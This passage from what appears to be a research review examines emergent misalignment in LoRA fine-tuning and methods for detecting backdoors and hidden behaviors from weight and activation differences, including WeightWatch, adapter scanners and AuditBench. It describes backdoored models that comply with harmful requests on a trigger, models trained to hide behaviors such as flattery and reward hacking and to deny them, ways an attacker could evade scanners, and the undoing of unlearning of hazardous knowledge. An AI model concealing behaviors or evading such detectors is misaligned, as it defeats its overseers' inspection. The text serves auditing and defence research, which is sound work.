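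In an experiment at rank 32, Drake and Eberstadt erased the persona direction from the activations throughout LoRA training, then restored normal processing for the test. Misalignment was 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they erased a random direction, while the share of the model's code that was insecure fell only from 10.4% to 8.0%. The adapter could therefore learn most of the task with much less help from the persona. This was a single run, but it suggests that low-rank training uses the persona because it is easier to reach, rather than because the adapter has too few directions to learn the task another way.

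### Other explanations for the rank effect

Soligo and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to the general solution's lower loss and greater robustness, not to limited capacity. These advantages could favor the general solution at any rank. This explanation fits the medical results well, but it does not explain why full fine-tuning on insecure code does not produce the general solution.

Drake and Eberstadt found that all their fine-tuned instruct models moved back towards the base model by a similar amount relative to their total shift, whether they were trained with LoRA or full fine-tuning, on secure or insecure code. Only some of these models became misaligned. These measurements count against another possibility, that low-rank updates do more damage to safety training because they concentrate their strength in a few directions and can create intruder dimensions.

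The size of the update might matter more than its rank. To test this, Drake and Eberstadt repeated full fine-tuning with a penalty on the distance from the original weights. Misalignment stayed at or below 1.1% with every penalty they tried. But even the weakest penalty cut insecure code from 9.9% to 1.1%, and the stronger ones eliminated it, so these models may have learned too little to become misaligned.

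Comparisons between ranks are also easy to confound. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) uses two LoRA setups for the same 14B model, one with a single rank-1 adapter and one with rank-32 adapters on all the target matrices. The rank-1 setup has twice the learning rate and an α of 256 instead of 64. With the usual scaling factor of α/r, its update is multiplied by 256, compared with 2 at rank 32. Any difference between these models could come from the scaling, the learning rate or the number of adapters rather than the rank. Drake and Eberstadt used a variant of LoRA with a factor of α/√r, which is meant to let one learning rate work at every rank. This makes their comparison fairer than most, if they kept α constant.

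### Experiments that put the peak elsewhere

In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) tested the capacity explanation a year earlier. Cundy expected misalignment to peak at intermediate ranks, because an adapter of very low rank could learn little and one of very high rank would behave like full fine-tuning. Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a version of the model specialized for programming, at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three runs at each rank. Misalignment peaked at around rank 50, close to the rank at which Drake and Eberstadt found it had nearly vanished.

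Cundy's misalignment rates were only about 2%, most of the effect came from two questions, and some misalignment remained at the highest ranks. The different base model may explain part of the disagreement. But if the capacity explanation fits both a peak at rank 1 and a peak at rank 50, neither curve is a strong test of it.

Another way to restrict training is to apply LoRA to a single layer. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct can become misaligned after training on insecure code even when the adapter covers one of its 64 layers. In tests of four layers, one at a time, the effect was large at layers 21 and 41, moderate at layer 31 and practically absent at layer 51. It was generally stronger at rank 32 than at rank 4, which agrees better with Cundy's curve than with Drake and Eberstadt's. If both cover the same matrices within a layer, a rank-32 adapter on one layer has half as many parameters as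 a rank-1 adapter on all 64. Rank and total capacity are therefore separate variables, and changing the rank in every layer changes both.

The single-layer adapters also did more than add one fixed vector. Adding the average shift that an adapter caused in its layer's activations could make the original model misaligned, but only when that shift was multiplied by 20 to 150, depending on the layer. At that strength, the model was less coherent than with the adapter.

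### When misalignment appears during training

If a low-rank adapter learns to write insecure code by adopting a misaligned persona, misalignment should appear along with the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that it usually appears later. They trained rank-32 LoRAs on insecure code for 12 open models and compared each with a LoRA trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. In the seven runs that produced misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the task on average before misalignment became statistically detectable. A weaker shift could have begun earlier, but the delay is some evidence against the idea that models learn the task through the persona.

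Training on bad medical advice again had a different result. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task, and stopping early could not prevent this without a substantial loss of skill. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar link between learning and misalignment in LoRAs trained on risky financial advice. Across the 29 learning-rate schedules they tried, runs with lower training loss were generally more misaligned, and any exceptions were small, at most about 5 points out of 100 in the larger question sets.

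Changing the schedule thus mostly changed how much the model learned. Rank seems to affect which solution training finds, at least for insecure code. In Cundy's experiment, the loss on held-out code fell steadily as the rank rose, while misalignment rose and then fell. This is some of the better evidence for such an effect, although it compares different kinds of data.

Task difficulty may also matter. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small model on artificial sequences. Each of six tasks had two valid kinds of answer, one of which they labeled misaligned. They then trained the model to give misaligned answers in one domain and measured how far the change spread to others. It spread further for tasks the model had already learned well than for harder ones. They suggest that well-learned tasks rely on computations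 shared across many domains, so changing the computation in one domain changes it in the rest.

On this view, how far misbehavior spreads depends on what the model already shares between tasks, which no experiment on rank has controlled for. This view also seems to conflict with the idea that models fall back on a general solution when a task is hard to learn. However, the artificial tasks have no harmful content. Askin and colleagues also measured difficulty by the model's accuracy before the harmful training, which may not reflect how hard a dedicated solution is to learn.

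### What studies of LoRA models can show

Many model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw, are LoRAs. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses five such LoRAs, each with a flaw that appears only when the system prompt suggests little oversight. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses rank-32 LoRAs for every flaw it studies, from flattery to exploiting errors in a reward. The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment used LoRA for all their open models, and in *Open problems in emergent misalignment* they listed full fine-tuning as something still to try.

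Such studies can show that a low-rank update is enough to produce a behavior, and that a particular activation direction controls it in the model tested, but they cannot show that the behavior is inherently low-rank. They are directly relevant to the many models that people fine-tune with LoRA because it takes fewer computing resources. The case for activation directions depends less on LoRA, because Wang and colleagues found persona features in GPT-4o, and erasing one direction halved misalignment in Drake and Eberstadt's fully fine-tuned medical model.

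Results about detection are the least safe to generalize. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 small model organisms with seven training methods, adjusting the training so that versions of the same behavior appeared about equally often. Four interpretability methods still identified the behavior much more easily in some models than in others. It was often harder to find when the researchers had included it in the data for the model's original preference training than when they had added it by fine-tuning afterwards. They compared training objectives and data, not ranks, but their results show that models that behave alike can differ widely in how easy they are to inspect.

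A detection method that works on LoRA models therefore needs testing on fully fine-tuned models with the same behavior. To isolate the effect of rank, researchers would have to tune the learning rate for each training method, repeat the training runs, and compare models that have learned the task equally well. They would also need to use more datasets than insecure code, since training Qwen2.5-32B on medical advice gives such different results.

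## Finding hidden behavior in the difference between two models' weights

An inspector who has both the fine-tuned and original weights can decompose ΔW without knowing what the fine-tuning was for. If a backdoor accounts for much of the change, its directions should be among the strongest in the decomposition, so the inspector would have only a few to watch. WeightWatch, a method built on this idea, catches nearly every use of the trigger in most of the backdoored models tested, including fully fine-tuned ones. However, it raises an alarm only when someone uses the trigger, and half the training examples for the fully fine-tuned models contained a trigger. Other scanners look for backdoors in the weights of a LoRA adapter without running the model. They can be perfectly accurate on adapters like those in their calibration data but much less accurate on a different base model or a new type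 of attack.

### Why a backdoor might dominate an update

Each training token adds a rank-1 matrix to the update. Ordinary text produces varied activations, so its contributions point in many directions and partly cancel. Poisoned examples contain the same trigger and train the same change in behavior, so their contributions should be similar and add up. Zhong and Raghunathan show that in the extreme case, where a matrix receives exactly the same input vector at every step, the total update has rank 1, however long training lasts.

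A real trigger appears in different sentences, so its contributions are similar but not identical. A backdoor's place in the list also depends on everything else that fine-tuning changed. Suppose a backdoor adds one direction of strength 4, a rank-1 change, to a matrix. If the rest of the update consists of one hundred directions of strength 1, the backdoor comes first. If thirty of those directions have strength 5 instead, the same backdoor comes thirty-first, and an inspector who checks only the top twenty will miss it.

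### How WeightWatch works

Zhong and Raghunathan presented WeightWatch at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It has four steps:

1. In each layer, subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned ones for two matrices, the last one in the attention block and the last one in the MLP block. Both write their results directly into the activations that pass from layer to layer.
2. Decompose each difference and keep its 20 strongest output directions, the vectors u.
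3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between that direction and the activations of any token.
4. Flag any later input in which a token falls outside one of these ranges by more than 0.01, then widen the range to include it.

For example, suppose the similarity to one direction stays between −0.05 and 0.08 over thousands of conversations. If a later prompt contains a token with a similarity of 0.30, WeightWatch flags it, even though nobody has worked out what the direction represents.

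Zhong and Raghunathan also derive a limit on false alarms. Take one direction and n ordinary conversations from the same source. The newest conversation is as likely as any other to have the highest similarity, so its chance of setting a new maximum is 1/n. Its chance of setting a new minimum is also 1/n. With t directions, the chance of at least one new extreme is at most about

2t/n

In a model with 32 layers, WeightWatch skips the last three for numerical stability and monitors 40 directions in each of the other 29, or 1,160 in total. After 45,000 conversations, the limit is 2 × 1,160 / 45,000, or 5.2%. Keeping separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's doubles the limit to 10.3%.

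The measured rates were far lower, between 0.2% and 0.7%. The tolerance of 0.01 prevents some false alarms, and the formula counts an odd conversation once for every range it falls outside, which can be several. The derivation assumes that future conversations resemble past ones, so a new group of users writing in another language could cause many more false alarms.

### Detection rates by training method

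Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on backdoored versions of Llama 2 7B that comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. They trained the fully fine-tuned models themselves and took most of the others from earlier studies. The last column gives the share of triggered conversations that WeightWatch had flagged by the end of the model's answer:

| Training method | Trigger | Models or checkpoints | Flagged |
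|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One rare word | 1 | 100% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 1 | 100% |
| LoRA | Any one of three words | 1 | 66.7% |
| LoRA | A phrase giving the year | 1 | 100% |
| LoRA | A phrase about OpenAI | 1 | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | One rare word | 15 | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 15 | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 15 | 93.3% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | One phrase | 5 | 99.8% |

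Zhong and Raghunathan summarize these results as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the LoRA model at 66.7%. They believe its rate is low because two of its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", also appear often in ordinary conversations. This can be only part of the explanation, because when they trained a similar model with three rare words, the share flagged by the end rose only to 69.7%, although the share flagged before the model began to answer rose from 27.3% to 52.5%.

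The misses among the fully fine-tuned models all came from checkpoints saved at step 100 or 200, before the backdoor fully formed at around step 250. WeightWatch flagged every triggered prompt in all 27 checkpoints from step 300 onwards.

An earlier version of the study reported detection rates of 56% to 99% for full fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan found that those models gave incoherent answers because their training data was small and inconsistent, so they generated new data and retrained them. The detection rate for triggers made of two words together then rose from 56% to 100%, with no change in the detection method. Detection rates like these therefore depend on how the test models were trained as well as on the detector.

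### How much these rates show about rank

The LoRA results are weak evidence on whether backdoors are naturally low-rank. If an adapter's rank is 20 or less, its 20 strongest output directions span every output it can produce, so they must include the backdoor.

Full fine-tuning is a better test, because 20 directions are only 0.5% of the 4,096 that each of these matrices can write to. But the training data made the backdoor unusually prominent. Zhong and Raghunathan used 626 prompts, half of them harmful, and included each one with and without the trigger, so half of the 1,252 examples contained the trigger. Installing the backdoor was almost the only purpose of the fine-tuning.

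An attacker could instead hide a few poisoned examples among many ordinary ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves strong traces in a model's activations, and that mixing in pretraining data largely removes them. Mixing in ordinary examples might similarly weaken the singular directions of a backdoor, though Minder and colleagues studied activations, not the spectrum of ΔW.

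The models trained with poisoned reinforcement learning provide the best evidence. Zhong and Raghunathan compared them with the Llama 2 7B base model, so ΔW also included the changes that had turned the base model into a chat assistant. The backdoor was still visible among the strongest directions. In one model, a single direction cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. That direction was the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so checking only the top one would have missed it.

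The directions also carried information that the size of the change did not. On the same five models, Zhong and Raghunathan tried flagging inputs by the size of the difference between the two models' activations. This caught between 11.5% and 97.4% of triggered prompts at a 2% false-positive rate, while WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% at a lower false-positive rate.

Even so, a single token outside the normal range along any one of 1,160 directions is enough to raise a flag, so a backdoor that used hundreds of directions in every matrix could still raise one. The results show that a trigger has some detectable effect along the strongest directions, but they don't show that the behavior depends on those directions.

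In some models, the trace may not be specific to ΔW. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base model, they detected every triggered input in some models but did little better than chance in others. Where detection succeeded, fine-tuning may have added new directions to the top singular vectors of the full weight matrix, as low-rank LoRAs do when they create intruder dimensions. Alternatively, a rare trigger phrase may produce unusual activations along many directions, including some that fine-tuning barely changed. Testing the same phrases on a model with similar fine-tuning but no backdoor would help distinguish these explanations.

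WeightWatch also can't give a warning before the trigger appears. If the trigger appears while WeightWatch is still setting its normal ranges, it will treat the trigger as normal. An attacker who knows the method could also reorder the model's internal coordinates, which leaves its behavior unchanged but makes subtracting the base weights meaningless. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that this would be easy to detect, because the difference from the base model would be enormous.

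### Detecting and reversing unlearning

When an input falls outside the range for a direction, WeightWatch can flag it and also erase that direction from the activations, to test whether the model's behavior depends on it.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on three models that had undergone unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to suppress particular knowledge or abilities. One was trained to forget Harry Potter, another, Zephyr-RMU, to forget hazardous facts about biology and cybersecurity, and a third to break down when it began to produce harmful content. WeightWatch flagged 91.0%, 36.2% and 95.4% of conversations on the forbidden subjects, respectively, with false-positive rates of at most 1.8%.

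Even changes that were detected at a high rate could be hard to reverse. In the Harry Potter model, removing the flagged directions brought back some references to the books, but the model still named the wrong author. In Zephyr-RMU, unlearning had lowered the score on a test of hazardous biology from 63.7 to 31.2, and removing the flagged directions raised it to 39.7. When Zhong and Raghunathan narrowed the normal ranges so that more inputs would trigger the intervention, the score rose to 56.2, recovering 77% of the points lost to unlearning. Narrowing the ranges also increased false positives to 8.5% but left general knowledge almost unchanged.

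The third model complied with 82% of harmful requests when the attack combined removing directions with an opening that presupposed compliance. It complied with none when the attack used only such an opening.

The difference may come from the unlearning methods. Zephyr-RMU and the third model were trained to redirect activations when a forbidden subject comes up, so we would expect a few directions to matter. The Harry Potter model was trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on altered facts, which is closer to how most people fine-tune. In that model, the strongest directions revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, but removing them did not undo its effect.

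### Reading the strongest directions of ordinary models

An inspector might also use the same directions to learn what a developer's fine-tuning was about. Zhong and Raghunathan applied WeightWatch to the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each model on a million conversations, collected those with the highest and lowest similarity to each direction, and had GPT-5.1 summarize samples of ten in at most ten words. Then they searched the summaries for keywords.

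"Emoji" appeared in 26 summaries for Qwen, one for OLMo and two for Llama. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The directions correctly indicated that Qwen used emoji most, but they did not reveal the large difference between OLMo and Llama. All three models also had directions related to writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and the researchers found such material in OLMo's public training data.

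That data makes it possible to check what the method misses. Midjourney prompts made up only 0.10% to 0.13% of the two OLMo datasets that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled, but three summaries mentioned them. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7%, but no summary mentioned it. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the political examples may not have changed the model's behavior much. This is plausible, but an inspector without the training data could not tell whether the behavior had changed little or the method had missed a change.

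Singular vectors also need not match behaviors one to one. Suppose that training on poetry and training on emoji each change a matrix with strength 10, along perpendicular directions:

ΔW = 10u₁v₁ᵀ + 10u₂v₂ᵀ

Replacing u₁ and u₂ with (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and (u₁ − u₂)/√2, and changing the input directions the same way, gives exactly the same matrix. The decomposition could therefore return two directions that each mix poetry with emoji. This does little harm to WeightWatch's alarms, since a trigger can still push a mixed direction out of range, but it makes labels unreliable. For one Llama direction, two of the ten sampled conversations were about Chinese politics and the other eight were unrelated. The short summary mentioned only that sentences broke off in the middle.

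### Scanning an adapter without running it

With LoRA, people often share only the adapter, so anyone who downloads it has ΔW without subtracting one model's weights from another's. A scanner can compare the singular values of ΔW with those of adapters known to be clean or poisoned, without needing a trigger or running the model. This tests something different from what WeightWatch tests. Clean and poisoned adapters both have low rank by construction, and a classifier can tell them apart by any consistent difference, even if the poisoned ones do not use fewer directions.

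Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, expected backdoors to concentrate the update in a few strong directions. They took rank-16 adapters and computed five statistics for each of four attention matrices in layer 21:

- the largest singular value
- the overall size of the update
- the largest singular value as a share of the sum of all of them
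- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate
- the kurtosis of the matrix entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme

The resulting 20 numbers went into logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds them up with learned weights.

They trained a separate classifier for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. The clean ones came from eight datasets covering instructions, reasoning, question answering, programming and classification. The poisoned ones responded to either a rare token or the phrase "Important update:", and 1%, 3% or 5% of their training data was poisoned. Each classifier correctly labeled all 100 new adapters for its model, 50 clean and 50 poisoned.

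The new adapters used the same two kinds of trigger, so the test does not cover unfamiliar attacks. Although there were no false alarms among the 50 clean adapters, the true rate could still be almost 6%, or nearly 6,000 false alarms among 100,000 clean adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues list the datasets behind the clean adapters but not those behind the poisoned ones. If the datasets differed, the classifier might partly have learned to recognize them.

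Concentration accounted for only part of the result. The AUC measures how well a statistic separates two groups. Here, it is the probability that a random poisoned adapter scores higher than a random clean one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. The largest singular value's share had an average AUC between 0.75 and 0.83, depending on the model. Kurtosis, which describes individual matrix entries rather than directions, did much better for the Llama model, at 0.98.

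More direct evidence came from translating the strongest direction of one Llama matrix into the tokens it promotes. The researchers looked for the start of "HACKED", the backdoor's output, among the top 20 tokens and recorded position 21 if it was missing. The average position was 4.75 with 5% poisoned data, 9.59 with 3% and 20.35 with 1%. The strongest direction thus often revealed the backdoor when more of the data was poisoned, but almost never at the lowest rate. The adapters with 1% poisoned data must have been detected through something other than a readable top direction.

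### A detector that worked for one base model

The best evidence against a dominant backdoor direction comes from a comparison of clean and poisoned adapters trained on the same task. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained rank-16 adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B to classify prompts as harmless or as injection attacks, which try to override a model's instructions. The trigger, a citation of a particular internet standard, made the poisoned classifier label attacks as harmless. In one run, adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones made the trigger work every time, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed above 95%.

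Lelle compared 30 poisoned adapters with 4 clean ones that differed only in their random seeds. The variation in update size across the model's 196 adapted matrices separated the two groups perfectly. Most measures of spectral concentration had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64, close to chance. Lelle concludes that the backdoor made the updates larger across many matrices and did not appear as a dominant singular direction.

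The rejection is slightly too strong. The average entropy of the singular values in MLP matrices was lower in poisoned adapters, with an AUC of 0.92, which indicates some concentration, although size separated the groups better.

It is also unclear whether the size statistic detects a backdoor or just unusual training data. Adapters trained with three or five poisoned examples did not respond to the trigger at all, yet both had higher values than every clean adapter. The value for five examples was higher than the average for fifteen, the number at which the backdoor had started to work.

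The separation did not hold in a larger model. With 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters for Qwen 2.5 7B, the same statistic had an AUC of 0.65, and none of the 19 weight statistics exceeded 0.70. Changing the random seed altered the update's size more than adding poison did. In a small test on Llama 3.2 1B, a different statistic separated the adapters, while the original one's AUC fell to 0.56. Even for the original model, the threshold for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

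Lelle's behavioral detector transferred better. It adds 21 phrases to attack prompts and measures how often each phrase makes the classifier label the prompts harmless. A high average, or one phrase far above the average, suggests a backdoor. The threshold chosen for the 1.5B model also correctly separated one clean 7B adapter from six poisoned ones. However, at least one phrase has to resemble the trigger. Any citation from the same series of standards as the trigger was enough, but without one the detector missed 13% to 17% of the poisoned 1.5B adapters. With a different trigger, made from common words, the check for a single outlying phrase failed completely when no test phrase was similar.

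Lelle also tested where the backdoor acted in one 1.5B adapter. Replacing the output of the last MLP matrix in layers 18 to 21 with a clean adapter's output cut the attack's success rate from 73% to 3%. Doing the same with one of the attention matrices didn't bring the rate below 47% for any group of four layers. The test traces the backdoor to a part of the network but doesn't show that it lies in a few directions, because it replaced the matrices' entire output. The matrix that mattered most was not the one whose weights had grown most, so the size of a change was a poor guide to its effect even within the MLP block.

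Limiting the rank made the backdoor harder to install. With 25 poisoned examples, it worked 53% of the time at rank 8 and every time at ranks 16 and 32, while accuracy on the classification task hardly changed. A backdoor this simple takes so few bits to encode that it should fit in a rank-1 update, so it is more likely that training at rank 8 had not yet produced a reliable version than that rank 8 was too small to hold one.

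### Attacks that the scanner has not seen

A useful scanner has to recognize attacks that were not in its training data. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) tests for this ability on PADBench, a public collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. Its scanner computes 16 spectral statistics, including stable rank, for each attention head in every layer. For Llama-2-7B, this gives about 49,000 numbers per adapter, which again go into logistic regression.

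In the main test, all adapters had learned to classify news articles. The scanner trained on three kinds of trigger and then had to recognize a fourth. Pitzalis and colleagues compared it with a neural network that reads the full weight updates and with an implementation of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' method that summarizes a layer in five numbers, not 20. These are the AUCs:

| Trigger left out of training | Z-PEFT | Neural network on full updates | Five statistics |
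|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.366 |
| Rare words | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.445 |
| A particular sentence structure | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.460 |
| A particular writing style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.602 |

The five statistics did no better than chance overall. This is not a fair test of the 20-number version, which needs four attention matrices, and PADBench contains only two of them. But it shows that a method can be perfectly accurate on familiar attacks and still do no better than chance on new ones. Z-PEFT did much better, probably because it keeps the details of each head and layer, although the neural network had only 24 hours to train.

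Z-PEFT also does poorly on some attacks and adapter types left out of its training. When Pitzalis and colleagues trained it on a wider mix but left out one attack on an instruction-following dataset, the AUC was only 0.635, even though the mix included another attack on similar data. When they left out AdaLoRA, a variant that divides its rank unevenly between matrices, the AUC was 0.263. The pattern Z-PEFT had learned was reversed in these adapters, so it usually rated the clean ones as more suspicious. The most useful statistics also varied by attack and adapter type. For example, concentration and kurtosis were most useful for rare-word triggers, and stable rank for AdaLoRA.

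The signature did carry over between ranks. In adapters for one kind of attack, holding out any rank from 8 to 1,024 gave an AUC of at least 0.98, and holding out rank 2,048 gave 0.96. The signature therefore doesn't depend on limiting adapters to a low rank. But LoRA often leaves most of its available rank unused, so a rank-2,048 adapter is a poor stand-in for full fine-tuning. All the adapters in these three studies use LoRA or a variant of it, so the studies don't show whether the same statistics would reveal a backdoor in a fully fine-tuned model.

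None of the three studies tested a scanner against an attacker trying to evade it. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect that such an attacker could spread the malicious change over more singular directions and matrices, though this might make the backdoor less reliable.

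## When a hidden behavior is not confined to a few directions

Fine-tuning can change a model mainly along a few directions and still leave a hidden behavior outside them. The behavior's direction can be only the hundredth strongest in an update whose stable rank is low. Even an inspector who has the right direction may not recognize what it does. In one test, keeping only the strongest direction of each weight update exposed the hidden behavior 85% to 98% of the time in models that had learned it from written descriptions, but only 18% to 38% of the time in models that had learned it from example conversations. Hidden behaviors can also be detected when the update isn't low-rank. Full fine-tuning on narrow data leaves traces at least as readable as LoRA does, and the breadth of the data seems to matter more than the rank of the update.

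### From low rank to detection

Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. Fine-tuning changes each weight matrix mainly along a few directions.
2. The hidden behavior is among those directions.
3. An inspector who examines those directions can tell what the behavior is.

The first premise is true by construction for LoRA but often false for full fine-tuning, at least for the weights. Full fine-tuning updates can need hundreds or thousands of directions to account for most of their size. People who rely on the argument may therefore mean a weaker claim, such as that the update has a low stable rank.

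But a low stable rank does not put the behavior near the top of the list. Suppose a 4096×4096 update has singular values that fall gradually:

σ_k = 10/√k, that is 10, 7.1, 5.8, 5, …

The squared strengths add up to about 890, so the stable rank is 8.9. An inspector who examines the top 20 directions sees every direction with a strength above 2.2, and these account for 40% of the total squared size. If the hidden behavior is the hundredth direction, with a strength of 1, it makes up 0.11% of the total and the inspector misses it. It can still have a large effect on inputs that point strongly along its input direction.

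A behavior can also rank lower without getting any smaller if it is spread over more directions. A behavior confined to a single direction of strength 6 would rank third in this update. If it were spread evenly over 36 directions, its total squared size would be the same, but each direction would have a strength of only 1 and rank around hundredth. Real updates can be less concentrated than this one, as Yu and colleagues' supervised update was.

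The third premise, that an inspector can read the directions, is also doubtful. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) translates directions into the tokens they promote and points out that the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, because reversing both u and v leaves σuvᵀ unchanged. An inspector who finds a direction for flattery therefore can't tell from the decomposition alone whether fine-tuning made the model more or less flattering. The answer depends on which way typical inputs point along v.

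An investigator may miss a hidden behavior even when a tool reads the model's activations correctly. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviors and had an AI investigator look for them with various tools. One of the behaviors was to hard-code the answers to impossible programming problems and present the result as a complete solution. A sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into interpretable features, found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the investigator usually kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behavior.

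### Rank-1 truncation on AuditBench

The AuditBench models can be used to test the whole argument. Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained half of the models on 40,000 synthetic documents that described the behavior, and the other half on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it. Every model was trained with a rank-64 LoRA.

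Many of these models then confessed, meaning they described the behavior when prompted. To make them harder to audit, Sheshadri and colleagues froze the first adapter, trained a second one against confession and added the two together. They did this with two training methods, giving 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The more effective method brought confession rates below 2%, according to a post also titled *AuditBench*.

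*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes an attempt to undo the second adapter without knowing what it contains. The researchers decomposed the weight difference for each matrix, kept only the strongest singular direction and added it to the base model. They hoped this direction would carry the hidden behavior, leaving the training against confession in the weaker directions they discarded. They gave each truncated model 15 prompts that invited it to confess. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

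In one adapter for a Qwen 3 14B version of the benchmark, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the strongest direction in each of these held at least half of the squared Frobenius norm. The model's hidden behavior was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. When prompted to confess, the model with the full adapter said that it sometimes hedged too much. With the rank-1 version of the adapter, it said that it might be too agreeable with users who claimed certain professional affiliations, which is close to the truth.

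The audit succeeded 85% to 98% of the time on models trained on documents, but only 18% to 38% of the time on those trained on conversations. The first result is less of an advance than it seems, because Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator found the behavior in 83% to 87% of runs on document-trained models without access to the weights. It used a tool in which a second model writes many openings and the audited model continues them as plain text. Their investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was also smaller than the one used in the audit, which could explain the remaining difference.

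*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* takes the success of truncation as evidence that the changes from fine-tuning are geometrically concentrated. But it also reports that a second method, which amplifies the differences between the two models' next-token predictions without decomposing anything, did equally well. This concentration may have helped truncation work, but it is not the only reason these models were easy to audit.

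### Concentrated weights or readiness to confess?

The researchers suggest two reasons why truncation worked so much better on document-trained models. The first is that the stable ranks of these models' updates were more tightly clustered near 1 than those of conversation-trained models, which may have made the behavior easier to separate from the training against confession.

The rival explanation is that the document-trained models were already more likely to confess. Before the training against confession, they confessed 59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the conversation-trained models. At best, truncation returns a model to its state before that training. A model trained on thousands of descriptions of its behavior can easily describe it, but one trained only on examples of the behavior may not be able to. Truncation also did worst on behaviors that appear only in particular contexts,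 such as inserting vulnerabilities when writing a reward function.

Readiness to confess may not explain the whole gap, however. If a fully restored model had a 10.5% chance of confessing on each of 15 prompts, independently, the chance of at least one confession would be

1 − 0.895¹⁵ ≈ 81%

which is far above the 18% to 38% that truncation achieved. The true figure is probably lower than 81%, because confessions are likely to cluster in certain models and prompts, and the original rates come from different prompts. But the calculation leaves room for truncation itself to have worked less well on the conversation-trained models.

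The amount of training could also explain the result. With one pass through the data and eight examples per step, 40,000 documents give 5,000 steps and 6,000 conversations give 750. The document adapter may have grown larger relative to the adapter that suppressed confession, which would make its directions more likely to come first in the sum. If so, truncation tends to keep whichever behavior had more training, whether or not that behavior is hidden.

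A direct test would be to run the same 15 prompts on the conversation-trained models before adding the second adapter. If GPT-5 still couldn't identify the behavior, separating the directions better would not help. Anyone with both adapters could also check how much of the top direction comes from each.

### A model with 52 hidden biases

Each AuditBench model has only one implanted behavior, which is the case where keeping a single direction is most likely to work. The researchers therefore also tried truncation on a model from an earlier study by Marks and colleagues. It had learned in training to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models, the models that score answers during reinforcement learning. One is a preference for decimals, so the model might write that August has 31.0 days.

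The stable ranks of this model's adapter were much higher than those in AuditBench. The investigator had ten guesses, so it could identify at most ten biases. It identified none at rank 1 and three at each of ranks 2 and 3. At rank 3 it also began to suspect that reward models were involved. This was a brief experiment on one model, so the differences between ranks could partly be luck.

In practice, an inspector using truncation doesn't know in advance how many directions to keep. Keeping too few can remove the behavior, and keeping too many can bring back whatever suppressed it. It is reasonable to start with one direction when the stable rank is low, but stable rank measures how concentrated the weights are, not how many behaviors training has added.

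### Readable traces of narrow fine-tuning

Minder and colleagues had more success with activations, and their method does not assume that the weight update has low rank. They ran a model on 10,000 unrelated web texts before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations for each of the first five tokens. They translated the resulting directions into tokens, and also added them to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary prompts. A model trained on risky financial advice and steered this way recommended high-growth stocks when asked for a joke.

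They tested the method on 33 model organisms, based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, some gave harmful advice, some were hiding a secret word and one had acquired a love of cats. An AI agent tried to work out what the fine-tuning had been for, either with the activation results or by questioning the models alone:

| Evidence | Questions allowed | Identified the broad purpose | Identified it in detail |
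|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Questions only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

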